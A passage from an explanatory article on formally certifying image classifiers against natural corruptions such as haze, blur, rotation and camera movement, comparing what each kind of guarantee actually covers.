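$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C$$

where $C$ is the colour of the haze. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $C = 0.9$, a dark value of 0.2 becomes 0.55. As $\epsilon$ grows, the picture moves along a straight line towards a uniform colour. But the formula ignores distance, so a proof over that line doesn't cover real fog.

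*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presents an exact verifier for networks made of linear pieces. It can handle blurs and other filters if the set of altered pictures is a union of flat-sided shapes. The paper leaves open how to define a set of pictures that look similar to the original, so a better verifier doesn't by itself settle how to choose $C$. When a corruption has finitely many settings, it is simpler to check them all. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) does this for twelve kinds of change, including blurs whose kernel sizes are whole numbers.

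Most geometric changes produce curved sets of images, which researchers enclose in slightly larger flat-sided sets. To keep the excess small, they divide the range of the change into slices, but the guarantee covers the whole range only if every slice is proved. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) considered rotations of handwritten digits by up to 40 degrees either way and divided this range into 200 slices of 0.4 degrees each. The method verified 82.1 per cent of the slices, but it verified the whole range for only 15 per cent of the digits.

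*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of proof to a moving camera. When a camera turns, a flat road sign changes shape in the picture according to a known formula, and a single pixel may go from black to white to grey as the edge of a letter passes over it. The researchers enclose each pixel's value between straight lines. They use a limit on how fast the value can change, called a Lipschitz bound, to ensure that it never crosses those lines between sampled angles. A verifier then checks whether any picture with pixel values between the lines could change the network's answer.

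Their method ran up to 89 per cent faster than earlier work and produced bounds up to 7 per cent tighter. It exposed weaknesses to camera movement in standard test networks and in a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible. The proof assumes a nearly flat scene, a lens with known distortion and no objects that block the view as the camera moves. The method could therefore suit a sign-reading camera that wobbles on its pole, but not one that has to recognise pedestrians among parked cars.

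### Boundaries from manufacturers, words and collections of images

The most useful boundary for a particular camera may come from its manufacturer. *veriFIRE* (2026) verifies a wildfire detector against blur, using the sensor manufacturer's four-parameter model with each parameter limited to a range. The manufacturer's calculation was too complicated for current verifiers, so the researchers trained a small network to approximate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The proof therefore covers the approximation, and although the researchers argue that its difference from the original calculation is negligible compared with the sensor's noise, the proof doesn't establish this.

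Two other methods from 2026 handle changes that have no simple formula. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* describes a change in words, such as making a samosa rounder, and certifies how far an image can move in the direction the model associates with those words before the model's answer might change. There is no standard measure of what "rounder" should look like, so the researchers also inspect examples by eye. The certificate can be correct for the model's direction even if that direction doesn't match how real objects vary.

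*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (November 2026), the newest result, applies random changes along a data manifold, a curved surface that approximates where realistic pictures lie, instead of in every direction of pixel space. This let the researchers certify larger meaningful changes without extending the guarantee to unrealistic pictures. The guarantees also held for photographs of faces with a different mix of attributes. But what the guarantee covers now depends on how well the surface matches real pictures. If the surface is built from a collection with no pictures taken through muddy lenses, there is no reason to expect it to include them.

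### What each guarantee covers

The methods differ in the source of the boundary and in how strong a statement they support:

| Set | Source of the boundary | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Projected displacement | Photographs of other classes and the halfway assumption | Accuracy against the attacks tried |
| Learned set | Pairs of pictures and a chosen radius | Accuracy against the attacks tried, or a certificate over the codes if the researchers add smoothing |
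| Limits measured on people | People's answers for one task and one image collection | An estimate of average accuracy from random samples |
| Blur, rotation and similar families | A formula and chosen limits | A guarantee for each certified picture over the whole range, sometimes with a small statistical risk |

Even the strongest of these statements implies nothing about accuracy on pictures outside its set. If someone proves that a classifier $f$ is right on every picture in a set $S$, the proved statement is also true of a classifier that agrees with $f$ inside $S$ and is wrong everywhere else.

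Certified accuracy and benchmark accuracy can rank classifiers differently. Li, Rimanic and colleagues took a classifier certified against a combination of blur, shifts, brightness and contrast, and tested it on ImageNet-C at severity 5. It got 21.9 per cent of the pictures right, compared with 18.3 per cent for an ordinary network and 25.7 per cent for AugMix. Yet its certified accuracy for the combination was 32.8 per cent, while AugMix's was zero. On CIFAR-10-C the certified classifier beat AugMix by 67.4 to 65.6 per cent, but the guarantee does not cover that measured score.

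Certifying a classifier against each corruption separately doesn't certify it against corruptions that occur together, either. A classifier may withstand every blur in one range and every brightness change in another, and still fail on a picture that is both blurred and too bright. Combinations can be certified, but the 32.8 per cent for the four changes together required much narrower limits than the tests of single changes, with a blur radius of about 3 instead of 6 and brightness within 20 per cent instead of 40.

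A certificate can still give the engineer a minimum accuracy for a particular camera. If 60 per cent of the camera's pictures fall within the certified range of Gaussian blur, and the scenes are as easy to classify as ImageNet's, a certified accuracy of 51.6 per cent means the classifier will be right on at least 0.60 × 51.6 ≈ 31 per cent of all pictures. This minimum holds for any mix of blurs within the range, even if the classifier gets every picture outside it wrong. The engineer has to estimate the 60 per cent from the camera's own pictures, because the proof doesn't cover how often they fall within the range.
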